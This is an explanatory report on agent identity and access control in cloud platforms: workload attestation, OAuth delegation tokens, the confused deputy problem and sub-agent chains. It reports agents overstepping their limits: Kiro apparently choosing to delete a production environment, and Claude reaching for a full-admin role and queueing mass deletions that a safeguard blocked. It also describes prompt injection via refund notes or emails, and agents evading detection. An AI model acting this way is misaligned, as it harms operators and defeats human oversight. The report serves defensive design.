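People and ordinary programs have caused larger AWS outages than this one. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) reports that a typo caused an outage in northern Virginia that disrupted many companies' services. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

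Amazon's claim that the AI was incidental can be tested by supposing that a person or a script, a fixed list of commands, had used the same role:

| | A person | A script | An agent, on the newspaper's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would AWS have allowed the deletion? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who would have chosen it? | The engineer, at the time | The script's author, in advance | The model, at the time |
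| Could a colleague have seen it coming? | Yes, if the engineer described the plan | Yes, by reading the script | Not from the task alone |
| What would usually have prevented it? | The engineer's knowledge of the system | Review and testing of the script | Narrower permissions, or an engineer who read the prompt carefully |

Amazon is right that the role would have allowed the deletion whether a person, a script or Kiro was using it, but that doesn't make the deletion equally likely in each case. Someone who makes a typo meant to run a different command, whereas Kiro, according to the newspaper, mistakenly chose the command it ran. A script can also delete the wrong thing, but a reviewer can find the deletion by reading the script.

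Whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence, as Amazon said, depends on what the engineer would have done without it. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, whoever attempted it. But without the agent, an engineer with the same role would have had to decide to delete an environment that customers depended on, and few engineers would do that if a smaller change would work. So if the newspaper is right, the outage required both the wide role and the agent. "Coincidence" fits better if the engineer already planned to rebuild the environment, or read Kiro's proposal and agreed with it.

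Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders cannot check this because Amazon gave no error rates for work with or without them. Other agents have chosen drastic steps that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that when an engineer asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked both attempts. These examples don't show how often agents do this, but they make it plausible that Kiro chose the deletion without anyone suggesting it.

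Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production, and that this much access calls for peer review whether or not AI is involved. On that view, Amazon is right to blame access control, but it is admitting to a bigger problem than it suggested, because a role that lets one engineer delete an environment without a colleague's agreement was already dangerous before anyone connected an agent to it.

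Amazon said that one outage in its retail business in March 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a report that an internal document at first linked AI-assisted changes to a longer series of incidents. In the outage Amazon described, a person acted on the advice, so narrower permissions for the agent would not have prevented the mistake, but a second engineer might have noticed it.

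### Peer review for production access

After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon introduced what it called numerous safeguards, including staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder argues that adding them only after the outage fits poorly with Amazon's claim of simple user error. This is only partly fair, since a company can sensibly respond to one person's mistake by making it harder to repeat. But the new requirement suggests that, until then, an AWS engineer could reach at least some production systems without a colleague's approval.

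The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. The rule's wording is also unclear about what the peer reviews. If the peer reviews access, Ben could approve Ana's request to take on a production role for an afternoon, and Ana could then start her agent in the approved session. The agent could delete the environment a minute later without Ben having reviewed the deletion, and the record would show that Ana had followed the rule. Access reviews are still useful because they limit how many people can access production and for how long.

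If the peer reviews each change, Ben has to see the agent's actual command or code before it takes effect, and he may be the first person to read it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Only 48% said they always check code that AI has written or helped to write before committing it (saving it to the project's history), although 96% did not trust such code to work correctly. Two-person approval assumes that the requester understands the change and that the reviewer is a second check. If the requester has not read the code, the company has at most one check, Ben's review, and he may not know that it is the only one.

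A company also couldn't easily apply a stricter review to agents alone while their shell commands reach IAM under the engineer's own principal. A policy that made these requests wait for a colleague's approval would delay the engineer too, including in the emergencies that the company left the direct path open for.

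## Giving the agent an identity of its own

AWS can treat Ana and her agent differently only if their requests come from different principals. Ana could create a second user in the company's account and give the agent that user's key. But the agent would have to store the key somewhere, and anything else that could read that place could use the key too, as happened at PocketOS. A workload identity, which a platform issues to a running program instead of a person, avoids this problem because the program needs no stored key to obtain it.

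### Proving identity without a password

In attestation, the platform that runs a program signs a statement of facts it already has on record, such as which account rents the machine and which disk image the machine started from. An issuer checks the signature, matches the facts to an identity that an administrator has registered, and returns a credential that expires within minutes or hours. IAM policies can then grant permissions to that identity.

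The open standard for such identities is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Each program gets a SPIFFE ID, which looks like a web address. It starts with `spiffe://`, followed by the organization that vouches for the program and a path for the program. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, explains that SPIFFE replaces only the stored secret, so a company still has to decide what each identity may do.

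SPIRE is the reference software for the standard. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes how it works on a machine rented from AWS. For an AI agent on such a machine, the steps would be:

1. A SPIRE helper program on the machine asks AWS for the machine's identity document. This lists the account, region, machine number and disk image, and AWS signs it.
2. The helper sends the document to the company's SPIRE server. The server checks the signature, refuses any machine that has attested before, and makes sure that nobody has detached the original disk.
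3. The server gives the helper a SPIFFE ID that contains the account, region and machine number.
4. The AI agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. The helper asks the operating system about the program making the request, such as which user it runs as, and looks for a matching entry on the server's list.
5. If there is one, the agent receives a credential with its own SPIFFE ID, such as `spiffe://example.com/agents/sales-report`. The helper renews the credential before it expires.
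6. The agent presents the credential to an AWS service called IAM Roles Anywhere, which accepts SPIFFE certificates and returns temporary credentials for a role.

SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", although it contains no AI model, so an assessor who finds "agent" in a SPIRE configuration should check which kind it is. The method also requires a platform that can supply proof of its machines' identity. AWS's function service and its Fargate container service don't offer the identity document, so programs there have to attest another way.

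A SPIFFE credential is either an X.509 certificate or a JSON Web Token (JWT). The certificate links the SPIFFE ID to a public key. The program keeps the matching private key and must use it for every connection, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot impersonate the program. A JWT is signed text that normally works for whoever holds it, which is a good reason to make it expire sooner.

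A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but the agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds. Attestation establishes only which program is running and where, so the agent's certificate remains valid even if a customer's refund note misleads the agent. The helper often identifies a container as a whole, so shell commands that the agent runs there may also get the agent's identity.

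### What the cloud providers offer

AWS announced agent and workload identities in IAM on 1 December 2026, and they are now in preview. They follow the SPIFFE standard, according to 林's *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary. AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials, checks a program's actual environment against an identity template before issuing one. Tokens last at most one hour, and certificates last 12 hours unless an administrator sets a shorter lifetime, which must be at least one hour. The service that verifies the credential can set a further limit of between 15 minutes and 12 hours. The preview is free and supports AWS's Elastic Kubernetes Service (which runs containers), AgentCore Runtime (which hosts agents) and AgentCore Gateway (which connects agents to tools).

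KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) relays a report that every sub-agent will also receive its own credentials. The log would then no longer show ten sub-agents as one session. KBY Technologies found no date for general availability and advises companies to treat any design that depends on the preview as provisional.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity, an older AWS product, is easy to confuse with the preview. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* defines it as a service that manages identities and credentials for AI agents and automated workloads. The service has a directory of agents and a vault for the tokens and keys they use with outside services. Keeping a token in the vault is much safer than leaving it in a file because, according to AWS, only the combination of agent and user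 that obtained a credential can retrieve it.

However, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* points out that the workload identity in AgentCore's directory is separate from any IAM role. An agent's access to AWS's own services still comes from its execution role, so registering a new identity for a hosted agent in AgentCore does not remove any permission it already has to change production.

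Microsoft has made its counterpart, Entra Agent ID, generally available. An administrator first creates a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials, and then creates agent identities from it. Each identity must have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. Disabling a blueprint immediately blocks all its agents, and Microsoft recommends doing this when they must be stopped quickly. But anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials could act as any of its agents. Microsoft therefore advises companies to put agents under one blueprint only if they already share a runtime, secrets, file system and network, since a break-in to one such agent would probably expose the others anyway.

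Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how well the logs identify agents. Its planning guide lists distinct audit log entries among the benefits of an agent identity, but its FAQ states that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. The logs record an agent's actions under "service principal", Microsoft's ordinary identity for programs, so an investigator has to look up each identifier to find out whether it belongs to an agent.

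On Google Cloud, an agent can receive its identity automatically when somebody deploys it to Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service. Google Cloud considers this identity more secure than a service account because it belongs to one agent and lasts only as long as the agent does. The identity is a SPIFFE ID containing the agent's full address. To grant access, an administrator puts the same address in an allow policy, with `principal://` instead of `spiffe://`. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* adds that Google manages a certificate for the agent and gives the agent two default roles, which cover basics such as calling a model and writing its own logs. An assessor should count those roles among the agent's permissions.

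AWS's preview and Google's agent identity apply only to agents on particular hosting services, so neither covers a coding agent on Ana's laptop. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how a company can tell an engineer's requests from those of an agent on the same machine. Coding agents leave traces in environment variables. For example, Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` when it launches a tool. Steele's program supplies the laptop's AWS credentials. It checks for these variables and sends the result to an identity service, which includes it in a signed token.

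An agent could normally send a false report, but macOS 27, the latest version of Apple's operating system, lets a server verify that a message came from an unaltered copy of a particular program. In Steele's sample log entry, the session name is `aidan@amp`, after the engineer and the coding agent Amp, and other fields record the agent's session and the laptop's serial number. An IAM policy could use the same information to let Ana, but not her agent, read a file.

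Steele calls the detection best-effort. An agent could launch the tool without the variables that identify it, and AWS would treat the request as Ana's. An AI wrote the demonstration code, which Steele has not reviewed closely. The method is therefore better for investigating honest mistakes than for confining an agent that tries to evade it.

### How many identities to create

A company can create one identity for each agent, for each combination of deployer and agent, or for each task:

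| One identity for each | At Ana's company | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The report agent, whoever starts it | Few identities to maintain | Its permissions have to suit everyone who uses it, and the identity does not reveal who set the task |
| Deployer and agent | Ana's report agent and Ben's report agent | Each can have different permissions, and the company can stop one without the other | The numbers multiply, and someone has to remove identities when people leave |
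| Task | This week's repair of the refunds | Access ends with the task | Software has to create and delete identities all the time |

Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity by default. It says identical copies of an agent that run in parallel to handle more work can share one identity, because separate identities would improve neither access control nor accountability.

Microsoft also describes giving each user or department its own agent identity, but only where the total is in the tens to low hundreds. With five agents each, forty engineers would already need 200 identities. Fifty would need 250, the most that some third-party management platforms can create under one blueprint.

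For single tasks, Microsoft supports temporary identities that one agent creates for another and deletes afterwards, but creating them adds an unpredictable delay. The approach does not work for agents that need a full user account, for example to have a mailbox. Microsoft's *Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams* (2026), an engineers' draft from April, put the setup time for such an account at 10 to 15 minutes. A company's directory is limited to 300,000 entries by default, and a deleted account still counts toward that limit for about 30 days. If every agent session had its own account, 1,000 employees each starting ten sessions a day would fill the directory in a month.

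The draft proposed putting a session identifier in the token instead, with no entry in the directory. AWS's role sessions allow a similar compromise. If the company's own software requests the sessions, it can keep one lasting role for each agent and open a session with a new name for each task. The log then separates one task from the next, and the company has only one role per agent to maintain. But a session name doesn't narrow the permissions, so each session can still do everything the role allows.

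### Old permissions under a new name

AWS's guidance describes separating identities and separating permissions as two steps, and notes that people often treat them as one. The first step is to give the agent a service identity that no human uses. The second is to give that identity only the permissions its tasks need, with none carried over from a human.

Someone in a hurry may give the agent its own identity without narrowing its permissions. KBY Technologies observes that an agent under a broad role has that role's reach "whatever label its identity carries". For example, Ana could copy her production role, call the copy `agent-role-sales-report` and attach it to the agent. CloudTrail would then show whether she or the agent had replaced the report's code, but AWS would still let the agent replace it without Ben's approval.

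A narrow role can also let an agent take on a broader one. If the agent's role may take on Ana's production role, the agent needs only one request to be able to do everything she can. AWS recommends an organization-wide policy that stops any principal with an agent tag from taking on a role with a human-operator tag. The policy works only if both roles are tagged correctly, so an assessor should look for untagged agent roles.

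Even a narrow role can broaden over time. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns about teams adding a permission after each access-denied error without checking whether the request fits the agent's purpose. Each addition looks minor, so a reviewer who examines them one at a time may approve them all.

### Several agents under one identity

When agents share an identity, an attacker who takes over one gets the combined permissions of all. Microsoft's *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks* gives this as the reason for assigning each agent its own identity. At Ana's company, one agent might read customers' emails while another deletes old backups. If they shared a role, it would have to allow both jobs, so a malicious email could steer the first agent into deleting the backups. The company could not tell from the log which agent had done it, and could not suspend the role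 without stopping both.

A provider's default settings can create the same problem. VPNCentral's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path to sensitive Google* describes research by Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, on agents hosted by Google Cloud. The agents ran with an account that Google creates once for each project and product, and by default the account had far more access than the agents needed. The researchers extracted the account's credentials from an agent and could then read the customer's storage buckets. Google updated its documentation and now recommends agent identities and service accounts that customers manage themselves.

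### The confused deputy

One advantage of inherited permissions is that an agent with Ana's credentials can mostly do no more than Ana. An agent with its own identity isn't limited by the user's permissions. The report agent may be able to read every customer's payments, even if a trainee using it can't. If the trainee asks why a certain customer's refund is missing, the agent's answer may well include payments the trainee isn't allowed to read. AWS allows the request because it comes from a principal with permission to read them.

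This is the confused deputy problem, named after a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler on a system with many paying users. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and the same directory held the system's billing records. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

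Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources. It could write statistics because the operators had allowed it to, and it could write debugging information because a user had asked. When it opened a file, it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. Hardy proposed that users hand over a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a reference to a file that carries the permission to use it, and a user cannot hand over a permission they don't have.

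Ana's company could instruct the agent not to discuss payments with trainees, but someone would have to think of every such case in advance, as with giving the compiler a list of protected files. A firmer rule is to let only people who already hold the agent's permissions start it. Another is to allow a request only if both the agent and the person have permission to do what it asks, which requires the system to know both identities.

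The first rule is hard to keep once an agent has many users. Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes this problem on AgentCore, where all of an agent's users act through one role. A company using AgentCore must either give that role more access than some users should have or leave other users unable to do their work. AWS's principle is that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for", but a shared agent works for many people who should have different levels of access.

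Restricting who may start the agent also does not prevent prompt injection. A customer who hides an instruction in a refund note is trying to use the agent's permissions, just as the trainee did. The company can reduce that risk by giving the agent fewer permissions.

### Ana's agent with its own role

To rework Ana's arrangement, the company moves the agent from her laptop to AgentCore Runtime:

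1. An administrator creates the role `agent-role-sales-report`, tags it as an agent's and records Ana as the accountable person.
2. The role allows the agent to read the report's code, settings and error messages, along with some test refunds. It does not allow the agent to change production or pass roles to services.
3. The role's trust policy lets only AgentCore take it on, and an organization-wide policy prevents agents from taking on human roles.
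4. The agent gets its own account on the code-hosting site, which can propose changes but cannot approve them.
5. For now, only Ana may start the agent. Nobody copies her configuration files or notes to the place where it runs.

The agent's options are then much narrower:

| What the agent tries | With Ana's credentials | With its own role |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report's code and errors | Allowed | Allowed |
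| Propose a fix for Ben to review | Allowed, under Ana's name | Allowed, under the agent's name |
| Replace the report's code in production | Allowed | Refused |
| Attach an administrator role to a new function | Allowed | Refused |
| Log in to the database with the `migration` password | Works | The agent has no copy of the password |

If the agent tries to install its fix directly, AWS denies the request, and CloudTrail records the denial under the agent's role. The fix has to go through the pipeline, so Ben has to approve it. Ana keeps her own permission to change production in an emergency.

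AWS grades how companies handle agent identity on five levels. Ana's old arrangement belongs on the lowest, where agents and people share roles. A dedicated role for the agent is typical of the second level, and blocking agents from human roles is typical of the third.

The new design protects production only while Ana uses the hosted agent. If she finds it slow and starts another on her laptop, that one will again have all her permissions. A tool like Steele's could help the company notice the second agent. If the company also lets Ben start the hosted agent, the role in the log will no longer be enough to show whether he or Ana gave it a task.

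## Recording both the agent and the person it acts for

If a request includes only the agent's role, AWS cannot identify who assigned the task or limit the agent to that person's permissions. Including the person's identity alongside the agent's in each request allows AWS to do both.

The usual method comes from OAuth, the standard behind the consent screens for connected applications. In January 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, published RFC 8693, which added a way to exchange one token for another. According to Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, recommended in October 2025 that agents use delegated authority instead of impersonating users. Darinor believes that most agent systems still impersonate their users, but gives no figures.

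### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways an agent can act for a user. Under impersonation, the agent has all of the user's rights within a defined context, and a service that receives its token cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity while representing the user, who may have given it only some of their rights.

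A company could limit impersonation by issuing a token in Ana's name that can only be used to read error messages, expires in a few minutes or works only once. That would be much safer than giving the agent her production role, but the service would still have to treat the agent as Ana.

For the report agent, delegation could work like this:

1. Ana signs in and starts the agent. The agent receives a token that represents her, called the subject token.
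2. The agent gets a token for its own workload identity, called the actor token.
3. It sends both to the company's authorization server, the program that issues tokens. It also specifies the service it wants to use and the operations it wants to carry out there.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a field called `may_act`, which identifies who is allowed to.
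5. The server returns a new token for that service. In one of the standard's examples, such a token lasts one minute.

If the agent sends no actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends one, the standard lets the server decide whether to identify the agent in the token it issues. An assessor should therefore decode an issued token to check whether it identifies the agent.

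A decoded impersonation token for Ana's agent might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://deploy.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "read-errors replace-code"
}
```

The delegation token has one more field:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://deploy.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
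  "scope": "read-errors replace-code",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/sales-report" }
}
```

In both, `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service it is for, and `exp` is the time it expires. The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `scope` lists the operations the token covers. The actor, `act`, is whoever is using that authority.

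Suppose the agent asks the deployment service to replace the report's code in production. With the impersonation token, the service can check whether the token is valid, whether it covers the operation, and whether Ana may replace code. All three checks pass, so the service replaces the code. With the delegation token, the service can also check whether the report agent may replace code. The agent may not, so the service can refuse the request. If Ana made the same request herself, the service could still allow it.

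This works only if the service uses the `act` field. Programs that read such tokens normally ignore fields they don't recognise, so an older service could accept the delegation token and check only Ana's permissions. The agent could then do everything Ana can, even though the log of issued tokens would look right. To test for this, an assessor can have the agent attempt a harmless action that Ana is allowed to take but the agent is not.

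The agent's copy of Ana's token is another weak point. Exchanging the token does not cancel it, so if the deployment service also accepts Ana's token, the agent can skip the exchange and act as Ana. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the token being exchanged is meant only for the authorization server, which is a sensible precaution here too. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so if the company cancels Ana's, the agent's new one may keep working until it expires, unless somebody has built a way to cancel both.

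A single token can also cover more than its requester intended. When an agent asks for several operations at several services, the request covers every operation at every service. If Ana's agent asks for `read` and `replace` at both the test environment and production, the token will cover all four combinations, including replacing code in production. Two separate exchanges would let the agent replace code in the test environment and only read it in production.

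### Combining the two sets of permissions

An agent that impersonates a user can do everything the user is allowed to do, while an agent with a separate identity can do everything its own permissions allow. Under proper delegation, the agent can take only the actions that both the user and the agent are allowed to take. The token exchange standard provides a way to send both identities to the service but does not require this rule, so the company has to apply it in the authorization server or in the service itself.

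Suppose the finance team starts to use the report agent as well, and the company lets the agent read payments for them. Ana may not read payments. When she starts the agent, the three arrangements give different results:

| Permission | Impersonation (U) | Separate identity (A) | Delegation (U ∩ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-errors` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `propose-fix` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `replace-code` | Yes | No | No |
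| `read-payments` | No | Yes | No |

If the agent impersonated Ana, it could change production. With only its own identity, it could show her payments she isn't allowed to see, which is the confused deputy problem. Delegation prevents both problems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains that both limits are necessary because a user may ask for something company policy prohibits, and a company may give an agent tools that some users have no right to use.

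The overlap can be too small for the job. For example, the refund bug may appear only with real payments, which the agent cannot look at while it works for Ana. A colleague in finance could start the agent instead, but if that colleague has no access to the code, the agent could see the problem but not propose a fix. Copying a few payments into a test set, with the customers' details removed, would often be better than widening U or A for everyone, which somebody will be tempted to do.

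Some agents also have no user, and therefore no U. An agent scheduled to check the report every night may be acting for nobody in particular. AWS advises that such an agent operate under its service identity alone, so A is the only limit and must be correspondingly narrow. An agent that acts for a user should carry information about that user in its token but never take on the user's credentials.

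### Chains of sub-agents

The report agent may pass part of its work to another agent. Suppose the company has an installer agent, which other teams use to put code into production, and the report agent asks it for help. The authorization server can record this by placing one `act` field inside another:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/installer",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/sales-report" }
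}
```

The outer actor, the installer, is making the request, and the inner actor came before it. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost, and Ana would still be the subject.

The inner layers only record earlier actors. Under the standard, a service must ignore those actors and base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. In this case, the deployment service would check the permissions of Ana and the installer, who are both allowed to replace code. It would allow the request, so the report agent that started the process could get code replaced through another agent despite having no permission to replace it itself.

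To prevent this, each step has to start from what the previous step was allowed to do. If the report agent may take the actions in A₁ and the installer those in A₂, the permissions along the chain are:

- Ana: U
- the report agent: U ∩ A₁
- the installer: U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂

Each set of permissions is a subset of the one before it, so a step can remove permissions but never add any. The report agent lacks `replace-code`, so the installer also lacks it while working for the report agent. The service cannot determine this from the current actor alone, so the authorization server must apply the limit when it issues the installer's token, by leaving out any operation that the report agent's token did not cover. The standard allows the server to issue a narrower token but does not require it to.

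If a step in the chain could add permissions, Ana could not know when she started the agent how much she was authorizing. An attacker would also need to mislead only one agent to gain whatever permissions the next one could add. Surapani and colleagues treat the person who starts the chain as the source of legitimate authority and say every later step should stay within what that person delegated. AWS warns that the scope of an authorization can silently expand as agents delegate to each other, even where a company has role-based policies.

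The deployment pipeline is an exception to this rule. Like the installer, it changes production at the request of an agent that cannot do so itself, which may make the rule look too strict. But the pipeline uses its own authority rather than Ana's, and only after Ben has approved the code. It should therefore make its requests under its own identity, and the company should treat it as the end of the delegation chain. The exception does not cover an installer that skips the check on Ben's approval.

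Delegation can also branch and merge. If one helper works for Ana's agent and Ben's agent at the same time, it holds a token for each and must keep them separate. Otherwise it might read a file with Ben's permissions and put the contents somewhere that only Ana can write. Each request would be within one person's permissions, but neither Ana nor Ben could have made both.

Narrowing permissions along a delegation chain does not prevent an instruction from being misinterpreted. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that small misunderstandings spread quickly along a chain if each agent carries out any request that breaks no firm rule. For example, Ana might ask for refunds to appear in the report. Her agent might tell a sub-agent to make the total match the finance team's figure, and the sub-agent might write that figure into the code. All three would have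 stayed within their permissions. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person about it, which would help if the agent recognised the ambiguity.

### Two identities on AWS

An agent reaches AWS's own services through a role, so a token that contains both identities is not enough by itself. The agent's requests must also carry the user's limits.

AWS describes a chat application built on AgentCore. When the user signs in, AgentCore issues the agent a token that binds the user's identity to the agent's. But the agent searches the company's internal documents under its own IAM role, with a filter based on the documents' labels. If a programmer forgot the filter, the search would cover everything the agent's role allows (A), instead of only what both the user and the agent are allowed to access (U ∩ A). An assessor should find out where the application applies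 the user's limits, because the combined token does not prove that the application applies them.

A recent improvement to AWS's trusted identity propagation carries facts about both the person and the agent from a company's login system into AWS, where IAM policies can use them. Steele's tool for detecting agents on a laptop relies on this improvement.

Amazon WorkSpaces, a cloud desktop service, has a version for agents that became generally available in June 2026. Each agent gets its own desktop and works by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so it can use older business software that has no programming interface. *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that AWS added on-behalf-of sign-in in November. An agent that signs in this way acts as the user, with the user's directory identity, permissions and Group Policies (settings a company applies centrally to its users' desktops).

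The company's identity service authenticates the user and the agent separately, and the work record contains both identities, according to the Korean news report *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026). The agent gets temporary credentials for each session, and the company can choose which desktops and permissions each agent has.

In the standard's terms, this looks like a mixture of delegation and impersonation. AWS can distinguish the agent from the user when the agent opens the desktop. An accounting program on that desktop probably cannot, if it relies on the user's directory identity to set permissions. Jones and colleagues foresaw such cases, in which parts of an identity system can detect an impersonation but the final service cannot. Each agent's settings can block it from a desktop altogether. Once the agent is inside the accounting program, though, it can probably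 do whatever the user can, so if an employee can both enter and pay an invoice, the agent probably can too.

### The state of the standards

Delegation can work within one company today, because the company controls the authorization server and can adapt its services. It is harder between companies, because they have to agree on what the fields mean. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the IETF, McGuinness (2026) says that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token. Companies therefore use their own conventions.

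The *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* would keep three identities apart: `client_id` is the registered application, `sub` is the person who authorizes the action, and the `sub` inside `act` is whoever carries it out. Another field, `sub_profile`, would give the type of each party. A service that wants stricter rules for AI agents needs to know the type, because the actor in a token may instead be a human administrator. The draft also covers how authorization servers and services can signal support for the format, which would make a service less likely to silently ignore the actor. McGuinness submitted the first version in April 2026, and it expired on 1 November. The IETF does not endorse individual drafts, so a company that builds on this one should expect changes.

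Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agents were a recurring subject at the IETF's 127th meeting. The OAuth and workload identity working groups both discussed them, and an exploratory session covered delegation and traceability. Flanagan finds most of the problems familiar from decades of identity work, and asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person behind it. An outside service that receives Ana's name with every request could build up a detailed record of her work. The token exchange standard recommends including as little personal data as possible, and permits a pseudonym for the user. Ana's company could keep the link between pseudonym and person to itself, and still find out who had started an agent.

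NIST is at an early stage too. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE could apply to agents. The center's questions included how to handle delegation when an agent acts for someone, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to authorize an action. A concept paper sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot yet hold a company to it.

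South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, had already proposed a fuller design based on OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. It uses a token for the user, a token for the agent, and a delegation token that links them and sets out what the agent may do. The agent's token can include the agent's properties as well as its name, so a service could take into account what kind of system it is dealing with. They also suggest translating a user's plain-language instructions into structured permissions that a person can check and a computer can enforce.

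Surapani and colleagues want every important action by an agent to be traceable to a person, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

### When the user already has the dangerous permission

Delegation keeps an agent from exceeding its user's permissions, but it does not restore two-person approval, because the user may already be able to take the action that the rule is supposed to control. Ana, for example, can replace code in production. Suppose her company adds `replace-code` to A because the agent's requests keep being refused. The permission is then in U ∩ A, and the agent can install its fix without Ben. The token will correctly identify both Ana and the agent, but only one person will have been involved in the change.

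No choice of U and A solves this. If the overlap contains `replace-code`, the agent can use it before Ben has seen the change. If it doesn't, the agent cannot use it even after Ben has approved the change. Two-person approval requires that someone other than Ana has approved the particular change, and a fixed set of permissions cannot express that condition.

The same objection applies to AWS's principle of December 2026 that an agent should have no more access than the person it works for. An agent with the same access as Ana would stay within that limit, and so would the agent on her laptop that used her credentials. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon suggested that Kiro had more access than the engineer in the Cost Explorer outage, so a cap at the engineer's permissions would not have prevented the deletion.

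KBY Technologies describes the December principle as least privilege applied to software that makes its own decisions. But Ana's permissions cover many jobs unrelated to the sales report. AWS's own technical guidance is stricter, limiting an agent to what its tasks require. The December principle therefore makes more sense as an upper limit on an agent's permissions than as a target.

Capping an agent at its user's access preserves any separation of duties that IAM already enforces on people. If Ana's role could not change production, an agent limited to her access could not either. The cap does not protect separation that depends on a procedure or on somebody's restraint. An assessor can find those cases by listing the actions that are supposed to need a second person and checking whether any user can take them alone.

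Recording both identities helps with approval tools that would otherwise count Ana and her agent as two parties. A tool that compares the person behind the change with the person behind the approval can refuse when Ana tries to approve her agent's change, or when two of her agents approve each other's work. It would not catch Ben's agent approving a change that Ben has never read, unless it also rejected approvals from agents.

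Ana needs `replace-code` for emergencies, so her company cannot easily remove it from U. But the company can remove it from A, along with everything else the agent's task does not require, without affecting her.

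## Working out what a task needs

Before the company can remove unnecessary permissions from the agent's role, somebody has to know what the repair requires. The agent has to read the reporting program's code and settings, the error messages in the program's log, and some test refunds in a table of test data. Pairing each of these four actions with each of the three resources gives 12 permissions. Ana's production role has 18,000, or 1,500 times as many. Both counts are upper limits because they include meaningless pairs, such as reading the code of a log. The agent proposes its fix through its own account on the code-hosting site, which IAM does not control.

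Anyone who knows the report can list 12 permissions in a few minutes. Doing this for every task is much harder, and organisations never managed it for their staff.

### Why roles are broad

Ana's role covers everything she might have to do in her job. Giving her new permissions for each task would have meant filing a request and waiting for an administrator to process it, perhaps several times a day, so organisations settled for one set of permissions per job. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that this reason no longer holds for agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions almost instantly.

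Companies could also tolerate broad roles because their staff face other limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists supervision, professional obligations and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. Software can reproduce some of these limits, for instance by requiring independent approval, but an agent has no career to protect.

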